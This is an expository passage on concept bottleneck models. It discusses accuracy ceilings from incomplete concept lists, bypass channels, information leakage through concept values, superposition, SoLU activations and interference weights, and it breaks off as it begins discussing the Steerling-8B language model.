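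Concept completeness is the share of the needed information that the list contains. Debot and Marra discuss a score for it, introduced by Havasi and colleagues, that divides the information the concepts give about the label by the information the concepts and the input give together. If the photographs fully determine the species and the four species are equally common, the score is 1.5 bits out of 2, or 0.75. The accuracy ceiling is also 75% in this case, but only by coincidence. With the 40/10 split, the score is 0.81 and the ceiling is 90%.

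*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) measures completeness against an existing model's outputs instead of the correct labels. A concept list can therefore be complete for a model that is often wrong. The paper defines the error as the smallest gap between those outputs and the predictions that any head, however complex, could make from the concepts. It also proves that this gap must be small if the concepts are enough to rebuild the model's hidden representation almost exactly and small changes in that representation cause only small changes in the output.

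### Why better training doesn't help

The data-processing inequality is a theorem that processing data cannot add information about what the data describes. Each step from photograph to concepts to species can therefore only preserve or lose information about the bird. A more powerful head can use general knowledge, such as which sparrow is more common, but it can't recover a detail of this particular bird that the concepts left out.

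Adding capacity can remove interference, as the second unit did in the earlier example of two targets sharing one unit. With an incomplete concept list, a larger trunk can predict "brown wing" more reliably and bring the network closer to the 75% ceiling, but not above it. Ordinary networks keep improving as they grow, so the capability lost to an incomplete list should increase with scale.

Adding concepts to the list can raise the ceiling but never lower it. Adding "streaked breast" would raise it to 100% if every bird of one sparrow species had a streaked breast and no bird of the other did. If 80% of one species and 20% of the other had one, the ceiling would be 90%. A concept equally common in both would not raise it. In principle, eight yes-or-no concepts could distinguish 200 species, since they have 256 combinations, but people choose concepts for their meaning, not for how efficiently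 they separate classes.

Each concept added to the list needs labels and gives the network another chance to make a mistake. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a network checks completed Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. The list is complete, because a board is valid exactly when all 27 concepts are true. But if the network gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently, it rejects about 24% of valid boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). In most other tasks, one wrong concept does not usually change the answer.

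### Ceilings in real datasets

Developers can estimate the highest accuracy a concept list allows by training a classifier on the true concept values. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) did this for PartImageNet, a dataset with 158 object classes but only 40 concepts, which describe parts that many classes share. The classifier reached about 12% accuracy. Three bottleneck models that passed on only yes-or-no concept values scored 9% to 10%, although they predicted 98% of the concepts correctly. An ordinary network scored 77%. The list therefore accounted for nearly all of the gap between the bottleneck models and the ordinary network, while other causes, such as wrong concept predictions, accounted for only two or three points.

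*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* measures how accuracy changes when the concept list improves. It introduces CREAM, a model in which a developer specifies which concepts may influence which classes. One test used FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories. The shorter list had eight concepts, such as "clothes" and "tops", which can't distinguish a T-shirt from a pullover or a shirt. The longer list added three concepts about seasons. The table gives accuracy in percent, including results with a bypass channel.

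| Task and list | True concepts | CREAM, no bypass | CREAM with bypass | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, 8 concepts | 60.0 | 57.1 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Clothing, 11 concepts | 100.0 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.7 |
| Bird species, 112 concepts | 100.0 | 71.1 | 72.9 | 74.9 |
| Smiling faces, 7 concepts | 84.5 | 80.7 | 80.9 | 78.5 |

Adding three concepts to the list raised the accuracy of the model without a bypass by 35 points, almost to that of the ordinary network. Adding a bypass helped about as much with the short list and hardly at all with the long one. For faces, the true concept labels predicted smiling better than the ordinary network did from the picture. These human labels apparently contained information that the network had not extracted, so a bottleneck trained on them had an advantage.

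The 100% for birds depends on the majority-vote labels. With the original labels, the figure falls to the 37.5% mentioned earlier, and Saralajew and colleagues describe the same 112 attributes as incomplete. The ceiling depends on both the concept list and how it is labelled, so a developer who wants the concepts to describe what is visible in each photograph should expect a lower ceiling.

### Lists written by language models

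A language model can easily generate a long list of concepts. In *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3 and Llama 2 for the features that best identify each class and the things people usually see around it. They then removed long phrases, near-duplicates and anything too similar to a class name. The last filter matters because a concept such as "sparrow" can predict the class without explaining the prediction. Their best bottleneck reached 80.02% accuracy on the bird dataset.

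A score like that doesn't show that the list is complete. Nobody has labelled the photographs with the machine-written concepts, so there are no true values from which to estimate a ceiling. The usual substitute is a similarity score between each image and each phrase, which can carry information that the phrase doesn't mention. Tapli and colleagues showed this with random strings of letters, which worked almost as well as real concepts in some designs. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the similarity scores are often noisy and that too many are high at once, which makes it hard for a user to find the concept that needs correcting.

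He and colleagues also changed the head. Their system gives a 70-billion-parameter Llama model the names of the concepts detected in an image, a shortlist of candidate classes and some solved examples, and the model picks a class. With the human-written bird list and the same concept predictions, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 81.5%, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary network. On a dataset of animals, it rose from 92.3% to 96.4%, above the ordinary network's 95.3%. Some of the accuracy loss attributed to an incomplete list may therefore be due to a weak head. But the shortlist comes from the original head, which uses exact concept scores, so it may contain information that the concept names don't.

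Choosing concepts by what the bottleneck still gets wrong seems more promising than asking for a long list. Stammer and colleagues' method selects features one at a time, and the early additions close large gaps between classes while later ones bring smaller gains. The finished bottleneck matched the ordinary classifier on most datasets, came within two points on dogs and skin lesions, and did better on flowers. But the features are named only after selection, so these results don't show that a list people chose in advance would do as well.

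### How a bypass restores accuracy

Developers often keep the incomplete list and add a bypass. The simplest version is a hybrid model, which places extra numbers next to the concept values and feeds both to the head. Only the task loss trains the extra numbers, so they can hold any information that helps with the task.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, attach the extra capacity to the concepts themselves. For each concept, their model works as follows:

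1. Two small layers turn the trunk's output into two vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". In the image experiments, each vector has 16 numbers.
2. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability p that the concept is present. The concept labels train this probability.
3. The model mixes the vectors, taking p times the "present" vector plus 1 − p times the "absent" one.
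4. The head receives the mixed vectors for all the concepts.

With 112 bird attributes, the head gets 1,792 numbers instead of 112. To correct a concept, a user sets p to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the model replaces p with the true value a quarter of the time so the head learns to respond to these corrections.

Debot and Marra count the vectors in this design as a bypass, while Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues say that all information flows through the concepts, because the concept labels supervise the whole vector. Debot and Marra seem right, because the labels only require that the scoring function can predict the concept from the two vectors. Two sparrows can both have p = 1 for "brown wing" and still have different "present" vectors, since the trunk computes those vectors from the photograph.

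The 2022 experiments compared this design with others on three artificial tasks and two image datasets. A "yes/no" bottleneck rounds its concept values to 0 or 1, and a "soft" one leaves them as probabilities. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Ordinary | Yes/no bottleneck | Soft bottleneck | Hybrid | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 99.3 | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
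| Trigonometry | 98.5 | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Dot product | 97.6 | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| Birds | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 |
| Faces | 26.8 | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 |

Some of the bottlenecks' losses come from their head rather than from missing concepts. In the exclusive-or task, the label is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is true, so the concept list is complete. The bottlenecks still fail because their head is a single linear layer, which can't compute that rule. In this task, the bypass makes up for that limitation.

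The trigonometry task is a real example of the 75% ceiling. The data are generated from three hidden random numbers. The concepts record whether each number is positive, and the label is whether the first two add up to more than zero. Half the time, those two have the same sign, which determines the label. Otherwise, the concepts don't help predict the label, and a guess is right half the time. The yes/no bottleneck scored 77.8% on 600 test examples, about as close to the ceiling as one would expect with that many examples. The soft bottleneck scored 98.4% with the same concepts, presumably because its probabilities also reflected how large the hidden numbers were, which is a form of leakage.

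In the dot-product task, the label is whether two arrows point less than 90 degrees apart, and each concept records which side of a fixed line one arrow is on. Arrows on the same side are less than 90 degrees apart three times out of four, so the ceiling is again 75%. But reaching it requires an exclusive-or rule, and the yes/no bottleneck scored 48%. About 23 points of its 50-point gap come from the concept list, and the other 27 come from the linear head.

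The face task has 256 classes, one for each combination of eight attributes, but the concept list includes only six of those attributes. Each combination of concepts therefore leaves four possible classes. Even the ordinary network was right only 26.8% of the time, so the missing attributes did little to lower the bottlenecks' accuracy. Concept embeddings were 3.8 points more accurate than the ordinary network, which suggests that the concept labels helped the trunk learn.

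Newer results also put concept embeddings close to ordinary networks. Alshami and colleagues report 75% accuracy for concept embeddings and 77% for an ordinary network on PartImageNet, where the true concepts support only 12%. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) reports 81.8% and 81.7% on birds. But a bypass doesn't guarantee accuracy if the head can't use it well. In two other models from the same comparison, the bypass supplies a logical rule for the head to apply to the concepts. The model whose bypass writes the rule scored 19.8%, and the one whose bypass selects from a set of learned rules scored about 0.5%, no better than guessing among 200 species.

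CREAM's bypass feeds one extra number per class to the head. To stop the head from relying on it too much, training switches off the whole bypass at random, with a probability the developer sets. On the clothing task with the short list, accuracy stayed near the ordinary network's even when the bypass was off for almost all of training. The language model Steerling-8B also has a bypass, called a residual.

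### Measuring reliance on the bypass

High accuracy in a model with a bypass doesn't show how many of its predictions still come from the concepts. In October 2025, Debot and Marra proposed the Sidechannel Independence Score to measure this. They describe all such models as three functions: one predicts the concepts, one computes the bypass signal, and one combines the two into a label. The score uses the test described earlier, in which the model predicts once normally and once with a fixed bypass signal, such as the average over the training data. The score is the share of inputs for which the two predictions agree.

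A score of 100% means the bypass never changed the answer. The score is an estimate, and a small test set leaves it uncertain. For a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs, Debot and Marra give a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 62%, but the inequality they cite gives about 56% to 64%.

Agreement can also be high when the concepts contribute nothing. If a model normally labels 80% of faces "young" and labels every face "young" once the bypass is held fixed, it scores 80%. The score therefore needs to be read alongside the accuracy of the predictions made with the bypass held fixed.

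The researchers also turned the idea into a training penalty, a loss term that grows as the two predictions diverge. Its weight sets how much accuracy the developer will give up. They tried 13 weights from 0 to 5 on five kinds of model, with three random seeds. All the models passed on yes-or-no concept values, and the task loss could not alter the concept predictions, which limits leakage.

One dataset had about 200,000 celebrity faces, and the tasks were to predict the labels "male", "young" and "attractive" from the other attributes, which were not sufficient to determine them. In the other dataset, the task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts identified both digits, so they gave the network all the information it needed to compute the sum.

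On digit addition, the penalty removed the heavy reliance on the bypass without hurting accuracy in models with neural network heads. Models with simpler heads could be accurate or independent of the bypass, but not both. Each possible sum has its own yes-or-no output, and a linear head can't, for example, pick out exactly the pairs of digits that add up to 9. One rule-based model was expressive enough in theory but failed to learn suitable rules. When the researchers supplied rules from a decision tree, it became almost perfectly accurate and independent of the bypass.

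On faces, developers had to choose between accuracy and independence, though the loss of accuracy could be small. The linear model lost only 0.19 points. Debot and Marra also tested random switching-off, as in CREAM, but it made one model more independent only up to the point where accuracy would have suffered. The direct penalty increased independence further, and correcting concepts by hand improved accuracy more with the penalty than with random switching-off.

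For an incomplete list, simple arithmetic limits how high the score can go. If a model has accuracy a with the bypass and b without it, the two sets of predictions must differ on at least a − b of the inputs, so

independence score ≤ 1 − (a − b).

On the clothing task with eight concepts, CREAM scored 92.4%, while a model using only the true concept values could score at most 60%. Unless the concept values leak extra information, the bypass must change at least 32% of CREAM's answers. For the concept embedding model on PartImageNet, the same calculation gives a minimum of 63%. A training penalty can remove unnecessary use of the bypass, but reducing it below these minimums would lower accuracy.

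### What remains of the explanation

A complete list doesn't guarantee a concept-based explanation either. Debot and Marra give the example of a linear head that puts all its weight on one bypass number. If that number contained only information that is also in the concepts, the completeness score would be perfect, but a user couldn't tell from the weights which concepts mattered.

Saralajew and colleagues tested how much of a concept embedding model's accuracy could be explained by its visible concept scores. With majority-vote labels, the model identified 76.9% of birds, while a linear classifier using only the scores identified 69.7%. With the original labels for each photograph, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A similar classifier using the full vectors reached 68.6%, so the missing information was in the vectors but not in the scores that users see.

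They then blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, such as the wing for "brown wing". On a scale from 0 to 1, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, so a user could see the prediction change while the stated reasons for it stayed almost the same.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that their model responds well when a user corrects its concepts, whereas a hybrid model barely responds. Their model also tolerates a few wrong corrections, which they suggest is because the vector for the wrong value still carries useful information about the image. That information makes the model more robust, but it also means that the vector contains more than the concept. In another test, they trained the model on 28 of the bird attributes and predicted the other 84 from its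 vectors with 94.3% accuracy, against 91.8% for a hybrid model. They read this as a sign of interpretability, but it could equally be a sign that vectors labelled with 28 concepts hold information about many others.

CREAM uses a different measure, the share of the model's predictive power that comes from the concepts rather than the bypass. Its developers consider a share above 0.5 sufficient, which still allows the bypass to supply almost half. Which predictions rely on the bypass probably matters more than the size of its share. In the clothing test with the short list, the bypass signals varied a lot for T-shirts, shirts and ankle boots, which the concepts can't separate from similar items, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses, which the concepts can separate. A user can then trust the concepts to explain why the model identified a top, but not why it chose a shirt over a T-shirt.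 Running the model with and without the bypass on each picture would show which predictions depend on it.

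## How concept supervision changes the features a model learns

Concept training can create unplanned paths for extra information, in addition to any bypass that developers add on purpose. A network trained to predict "red wing" may learn a feature that tracks red wings and little else. It may instead learn a value labeled "red wing" that also encodes the species. Or the value may track only red wings while another part of the network carries the extra information, where people can't read it. All three networks could be equally accurate on both concepts and species, so a developer can't tell from accuracy alone which one they have built.

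### When features come to match the concepts

Research on multi-task learning gives some reason to expect readable features. Johnston and Fusi (2023) found in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* that training simple networks on several tasks at once produced disentangled representations, where each underlying property of the input has its own direction, roughly at right angles to the others. If ripeness has its own direction, for example, a classifier that learned to separate ripe from unripe bananas should also work on mangos.

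Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, proved conditions under which this must happen. In their setting, each input comes from a hidden point with D coordinates, such as a fruit's ripeness and calorie content. The network receives noisy, distorted measurements of the point and answers yes-or-no questions about it. Each question asks which side of a straight boundary the point is on. The theorem requires that:

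- there are at least D questions, and their boundaries face in enough different directions to cover the whole space;
- the measurements contain some noise;
- the network gives the correct probability for every answer.

The network's hidden representation must then contain the best available estimate of all D coordinates. With the usual output functions, a linear probe can recover that estimate. When there are many more random questions than coordinates, the directions that represent the coordinates are also close to perpendicular.

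The proof works because the probability that a point is past a boundary depends on its distance from that boundary. Suppose there are two coordinates, measured with an uncertainty of 0.1 in each direction. If the network assigns an 84% probability to x₁ being above zero, the estimate must be about 0.1 past that boundary, so x₁ is about 0.1. If it assigns a 98% probability to 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ being above zero, the estimate is about 0.2 past the second boundary, so x₂ is about 0.18. Without noise, both probabilities would be 100%, and the distances could not be calculated from them.

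In experiments, recurrent networks and GPT-2 transformers both developed such representations once there were at least as many questions as coordinates, though the recurrent networks needed more questions before the directions became orthogonal. Real classifiers don't give perfect probabilities, but Vafidis and colleagues show that if the mistakes on different questions are independent, the error in the estimate is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of questions.

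Concept lists only partly meet these conditions. The 112 bird attributes could identify at most 112 underlying properties, and photographs also vary in pose, lighting and background. The theorem also does not guarantee that each concept has its own direction. "Red wing" and "red tail" may both depend on how red the bird is, in which case moving the representation toward one would also move it toward the other.

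Training a network on several tasks may also reduce the number of valid interpretations of how it works. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes tiny networks that compute logic gates from two inputs. Networks trained on more gates at once had fewer valid interpretations, up to four gates. Beyond four, the number of interpretations did not change significantly.

Concept-like features can appear without a concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, chose 22 units near the end of an ordinary bird classifier. An extra loss trained the species head to give the right answer when those units were set to the true values of 22 attributes. No loss directly trained the units to predict the attributes. Even so, the value a unit computed was higher for a photograph with its attribute than for one without it about 81% of the time,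 where chance is 50%.

### How "red wing" can encode a species

The link between probabilities and distances is a drawback in a bottleneck, because a head that receives only concept probabilities can infer properties outside the concept set if those probabilities reveal the distance to enough boundaries.

Even a difference as small as the one between the two sparrows' "brown wing" scores is enough to tell two species apart. Suppose two equally common red-winged species share every true concept value, and the network gives the first a "red wing" probability of 0.71 and the second 0.74. A head that subtracts 0.725 and multiplies by 200 gets −3 for the first species and +3 for the second. A sigmoid turns these into 5% and 95% probabilities of being the second species. The average species loss falls from 0.69 nats, the loss from guessing, to about 0.05.

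This code barely reduces concept accuracy. Compared with giving both species 0.725, it raises the average concept loss by about 0.0002 nats. The weight λ on the concept loss would have to be about 3,000 for this increase to outweigh the gain in species prediction. A moderately higher λ may push both values closer to 1, but the head can still use any remaining difference.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset that contained neither, so both answers were always "no". They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two probabilities. The true concepts are useless for this task, so accuracy should have been 50%,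 but it was 69%. The probability of "4" closely followed the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy.

Random, meaningless concepts also leaked information about the label, and the leakage grew as more were added. A long concept list may therefore predict the label well even if few of its concepts are relevant.

Another experiment removed a concept that the task needed. The data came from three independent hidden numbers, as in the earlier trigonometry task, but the label was whether at least two were positive. A network given the true values of only the first two concepts scored an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, the best possible with those concepts alone. A joint bottleneck with the same two concepts scored 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing third concept, with a score of about 0.75.

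Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled unit to represent the missing concept, but the labelled values still leaked information. Across repeated runs, the new unit predicted the missing concept with a score of 0.4 ± 0.4, so it often represented something else. Making the concept values uncorrelated did not stop leakage either, because two values can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

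The knee x-rays give an even clearer example. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained bottlenecks with one clinical concept instead of ten. A head that predicted the grade from the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint bottlenecks, which had to predict that concept from the x-ray, had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, and the best matched the ordinary network of Koh and colleagues (0.441). One clinical concept doesn't contain enough information about the grade to reach such low errors, so the predicted value must have carried other information.

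Sequential training leaked much less here. For each of the ten, its error was between 0 and 0.09 lower than that of the true concept.

Margeloiu and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected each concept in the bird photographs. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, even in a network trained on the concepts without a species-classification loss. They caution that the mapping methods may not suit concept models, but the maps are consistent with the earlier point that a network can match a wing-colour label without information from the wing.

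### The accuracy that leakage hides

Leakage can make an interpretability constraint appear to have no downside. An incomplete concept list should lower accuracy. If the bottleneck leaks, the model keeps its accuracy, but the concept values no longer represent the concepts they are named after.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the loss, which rewards a value for containing its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. They add a penalty that pulls each raw score toward +3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, along with random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The raw scores behind probabilities of 0.71 and 0.74 differ by only 0.15, so this noise would hide most of the difference.

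Tests of the penalty used deliberately incomplete concept lists. In Shapes3D, a dataset of simple 3D scenes, the task was to name an object's shape, but the concepts described only its colour and size. The table gives task accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Plain bottleneck | Bottleneck with the strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object shapes (MPI3D) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
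| Object shapes (Shapes3D) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The plain bottleneck lowers accuracy by at most half a percentage point on any dataset. With the penalty, the drop ranges from 1.6 to 75 points. The Shapes3D bottleneck was supposed to pass on only colour and size, but information about shape leaked through, and the model classified every shape correctly. Once the penalty removed this leakage, accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes.

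The last column is only an estimate of the hidden tax. On CIFAR-10, the penalty barely reduced leakage. The share of uncertainty about unlisted attributes that the representation resolved fell from 18.5% to 17.6%, so the full tax may be larger. But a strong penalty can lower accuracy for reasons other than reduced leakage. On the bird dataset, it lowered concept accuracy from 96.3% to 95.8%, while a weak penalty reduced leakage slightly and left species accuracy at 78.3%, no worse than before.

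### Two scores for leakage

A developer needs to detect leakage without knowing in advance what might leak. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores. The concepts-task leakage of one concept is

CTL = (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y),

where c is the true concept, ĉ the predicted value and y the label. I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty about the label. A negative result counts as zero.

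If four species are equally common and two have red wings, identifying the species requires 2 bits of information, and the true "red wing" label supplies 1. If a model's predicted value for "red wing" is 0.71 for one red-winged species, 0.74 for the second, and the same low number for the other two, it supplies 1.5 bits. The leakage score is then (1.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25.

The second score, interconcept leakage, makes the same comparison for pairs of concepts. It rises when the predicted values of "red wing" and "long beak" share more information with each other than the true labels do.

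Ordinary accuracy can miss leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two bottlenecks on 3D shapes, with λ at 0.1 and 0.01, and both predicted every concept and label correctly. The researchers then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which changed the exact values but no yes-or-no answers. The network with λ at 0.1 stayed perfect, but the other lost 67 percentage points of accuracy because its head had been relying on the exact values. That network also had higher scores on both leakage measures.

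Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with the accuracy lost in such replacements at between 0.49 and 0.84. For an older leakage measure, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The new scores also stayed near zero for yes/no bottlenecks, which can't leak through exact values, while the older measure did not.

The researchers varied one part of the design at a time and found several causes:

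- *A low weight on the concepts.* Raising λ reduced leakage, but not to zero. Above about 10, training sometimes failed on the main task, and leakage could rise again.
- *Values with room to spare.* Unbounded raw scores leaked more than probabilities, even at the best λ.
- *Missing concepts.* Shortening the concept list raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- *A head that is too simple.* When a linear head could not compute the label from the true concepts, leakage rose in 7 of 9 comparisons.

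The missing-concept experiments also show the hidden loss of capability. At low λ, networks with a shortened concept list were about as accurate on the task as those with the full list, but their accuracy fell at high λ, which limits leakage.

Parisini and colleagues recommend first estimating the highest accuracy the concept list allows by training heads, from linear to complex, on the true concept values. If no head is accurate enough and no further concepts are available, they advise concluding that the dataset doesn't suit a concept-based approach. Otherwise, the developer should choose values no more expressive than the labels, use the leakage scores to find a suitable λ, and train an ordinary network for comparison.

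That advice is strict, but it was written with medicine in mind. The example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the concepts don't cover. If the value for tumour grade also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to grade.

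In concept embedding models, more concept supervision reduced leakage in the probabilities that users see, but it increased the information about other concepts in the vectors passed to the head. Checking only the probabilities would therefore suggest that leakage had fallen, even though it had increased in the vectors.

Correcting concepts is also a poor test of these models. On two of five datasets, the vector for a concept's correct setting contained more information about the label than the vector for the wrong setting. Correcting a concept can then raise accuracy partly because it selects the more informative vector.

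### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model needs some leakage when its concept list is incomplete, because without it the model will be inaccurate and nobody will use it. On this view, leakage is benign if it supplies information that the concepts omit and stays separate from the part that a user changes when correcting a concept.

To encourage this, the training adds the loss that the species head would have if all the concepts were correct. In one test, a model with 22 bird attributes and 500 unlabelled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the same attributes. Its concept predictions were almost as good as the independent bottleneck's, and it responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five units with the largest weights for each species were the same as in the independent bottleneck, compared with 4.5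 between two independent bottlenecks trained from different random seeds.

This is good evidence that the model uses its named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that they explain its predictions, since 500 units with small weights can together affect a prediction more than five with large ones. The unlabelled units presumably account for much of the 26-point gain in accuracy, so the concepts alone would often have predicted a different species.

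The disagreement is partly about what counts as leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga counts information in a separate bypass channel, which a developer can switch off or measure. Information hidden in the third decimal place of the value for "red wing" is harder to defend, because it changes what the user's vocabulary means. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It accepts controlled leakage about the task when the concepts are insufficient, but treats leakage between concepts as always undesirable.

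### Features that share dimensions

A network can also store extra information outside the concept values through superposition, in which it represents more features than it has dimensions by overlapping their directions.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions but has to represent three features, "French", "recipe" and "legal language". It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart. When only "French" is active, with strength 1, the value along its direction is 1 and the value along each of the other two is cos 120°, or −0.5. An activation function that sets negative numbers to zero removes both errors. If "French" and "recipe" are both active with strength 1, the value along each of their directions is 0.5 instead of 1. This works well when the features rarely occur together, and most features of text are rare.

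A constraint against superposition should therefore reduce capability. With one feature per dimension, the layer would have to drop one of the three features. This reduction doesn't depend on a concept list, since it comes from limiting how many features fit in the network.

Superposition would also explain why many neurons, the individual numbers in a layer, are hard to interpret. A neuron may respond to cat heads, paws and the fronts of cars because it is part of several overlapping features. Concept training can align a chosen direction with a concept such as "legal language", as it does in Steerling-8B, but this doesn't by itself keep other features from overlapping with that direction.

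### What SoLU changed, and what came back

Researchers at Anthropic tried to reduce superposition through the network's design. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function in a language model's feedforward layers with

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The activation function multiplies each value in a layer by its softmax, a positive share that is greater for larger values. The shares add up to 1, so large values suppress small ones. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore keeps nearly all its strength if it has a neuron to itself and loses most of it if it is spread over many.

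The neurons became easier to understand, but models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. If the percentage held at every size, a SoLU model would need about 1.4 to 2 times as many parameters to match an ordinary model.

The researchers then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's output to a standard size, and performance returned to about that of ordinary models. In blinded tests using neuron activations from before the LayerNorm, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of the neurons, up from 35%, although the gain was smaller in the largest model.

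The repair probably worked partly by allowing superposition again. In a layer with eight neurons, a feature with strength 4 on one neuron has a length of about 3.5 after SoLU, while a feature with strength 1 on each of four neurons has a length of about 0.37. LayerNorm rescales both to a length of about 2.8, so the rest of the network can read the spread-out feature again, but a person looking at the SoLU output sees only faint values.

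Elhage and colleagues found evidence of such hidden features and acknowledged that SoLU may make them harder to interpret. They still considered it a net gain because people could understand more neurons. The version without LayerNorm gives a better idea of how much performance is lost when superposition is actually removed. A developer who looked only at the final loss and the share of readable neurons in the version with LayerNorm would have concluded that interpretability did not reduce performance.

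*Interpretability isn't Free*, a blog post about these results, quotes the broader worry that optimizing a network for legibility tends to hide the computation it actually relies on. A reply to the post suggests that clear interfaces between parts of a network might instead help training escape poor solutions, so interpretability could come without a loss of capability.

More recent work suggests that ordinary neurons are more useful for interpretation than SoLU's designers feared. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. A special activation function may therefore be unnecessary for this purpose. But a sparse description doesn't show that each neuron has a single meaning.

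### Connections that mean nothing

Even perfectly readable features would not make a network's connections readable. Features in different layers are connected through a shared representation with limited width, so the connections between them overlap too. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studied this problem in artificial examples, and *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) measured it in a trained language model.

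Their model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Its shared representation is only 256 numbers wide, so the tokens' directions can't all be at right angles to each other. The researchers broke the feedforward layer into 4,096 more readable features, then calculated the direct connection between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million connections. Interference weights are the connections that have no effect on the model's predictions or make them worse.

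In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The largest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh it, so the model still gets the word right. It would be a mistake to read the largest connection as part of the model's reasoning.

Turner and colleagues scored connections by how much they changed the predictions and by whether they lowered the loss. Those that changed predictions most were overwhelmingly helpful, while many others did almost nothing. Large connections were not reliably useful. Removing the 70% with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. If the exponent of −0.06 used earlier, which comes from larger models, applies here, undoing those increases would take roughly 5% and 40% more training compute.

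Removing 85% of the connections still leaves about 50 million for people to interpret, far more than the number of parameters in the original model. When the researchers kept only 1%, which is close to the original parameter count, performance suffered badly. Nearly half of the connections in a random sample helped on average, but the researchers estimated that 2.4% of the connections supplied 90% of the benefit.

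They suspect that a different set of features might make the model much sparser, but that better scoring won't. A concept list chosen by people is one such set, but people choose concepts for their meaning, not because they lead to few connections. If a language model has more concepts than dimensions, "legal language" could be strongly connected to an unrelated word for the same reason that "IN" is to "utions". A developer should remove such a connection and check whether the predictions change before treating it as an explanation.

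## Steerling-8B, a language model trained through concepts

Most research on concept models concerns image classifiers with at most a few hundred concepts. Steerling-8B is a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and its developers trained it from scratch on text labelled with more than 33,000 concepts. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concepts, so their study provides unusually direct evidence of how much capability language models lose to interpretability constraints.

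The study comes from Guide Labs, a company that would benefit from finding that interpretability constraints reduce capability only slightly. It raised $9.3 million in seed funding to bring interpretable models to market. Its home page, *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems*, advertises a platform called Clarity, which runs on Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues first released their report in June 2026, eight days after the company introduced Clarity, and released a longer version in August. They claim that concept training imposes "a small, fixed scaling offset rather than a growing penalty", but they also published several results that make this claim look weaker.

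### Where the concepts came from

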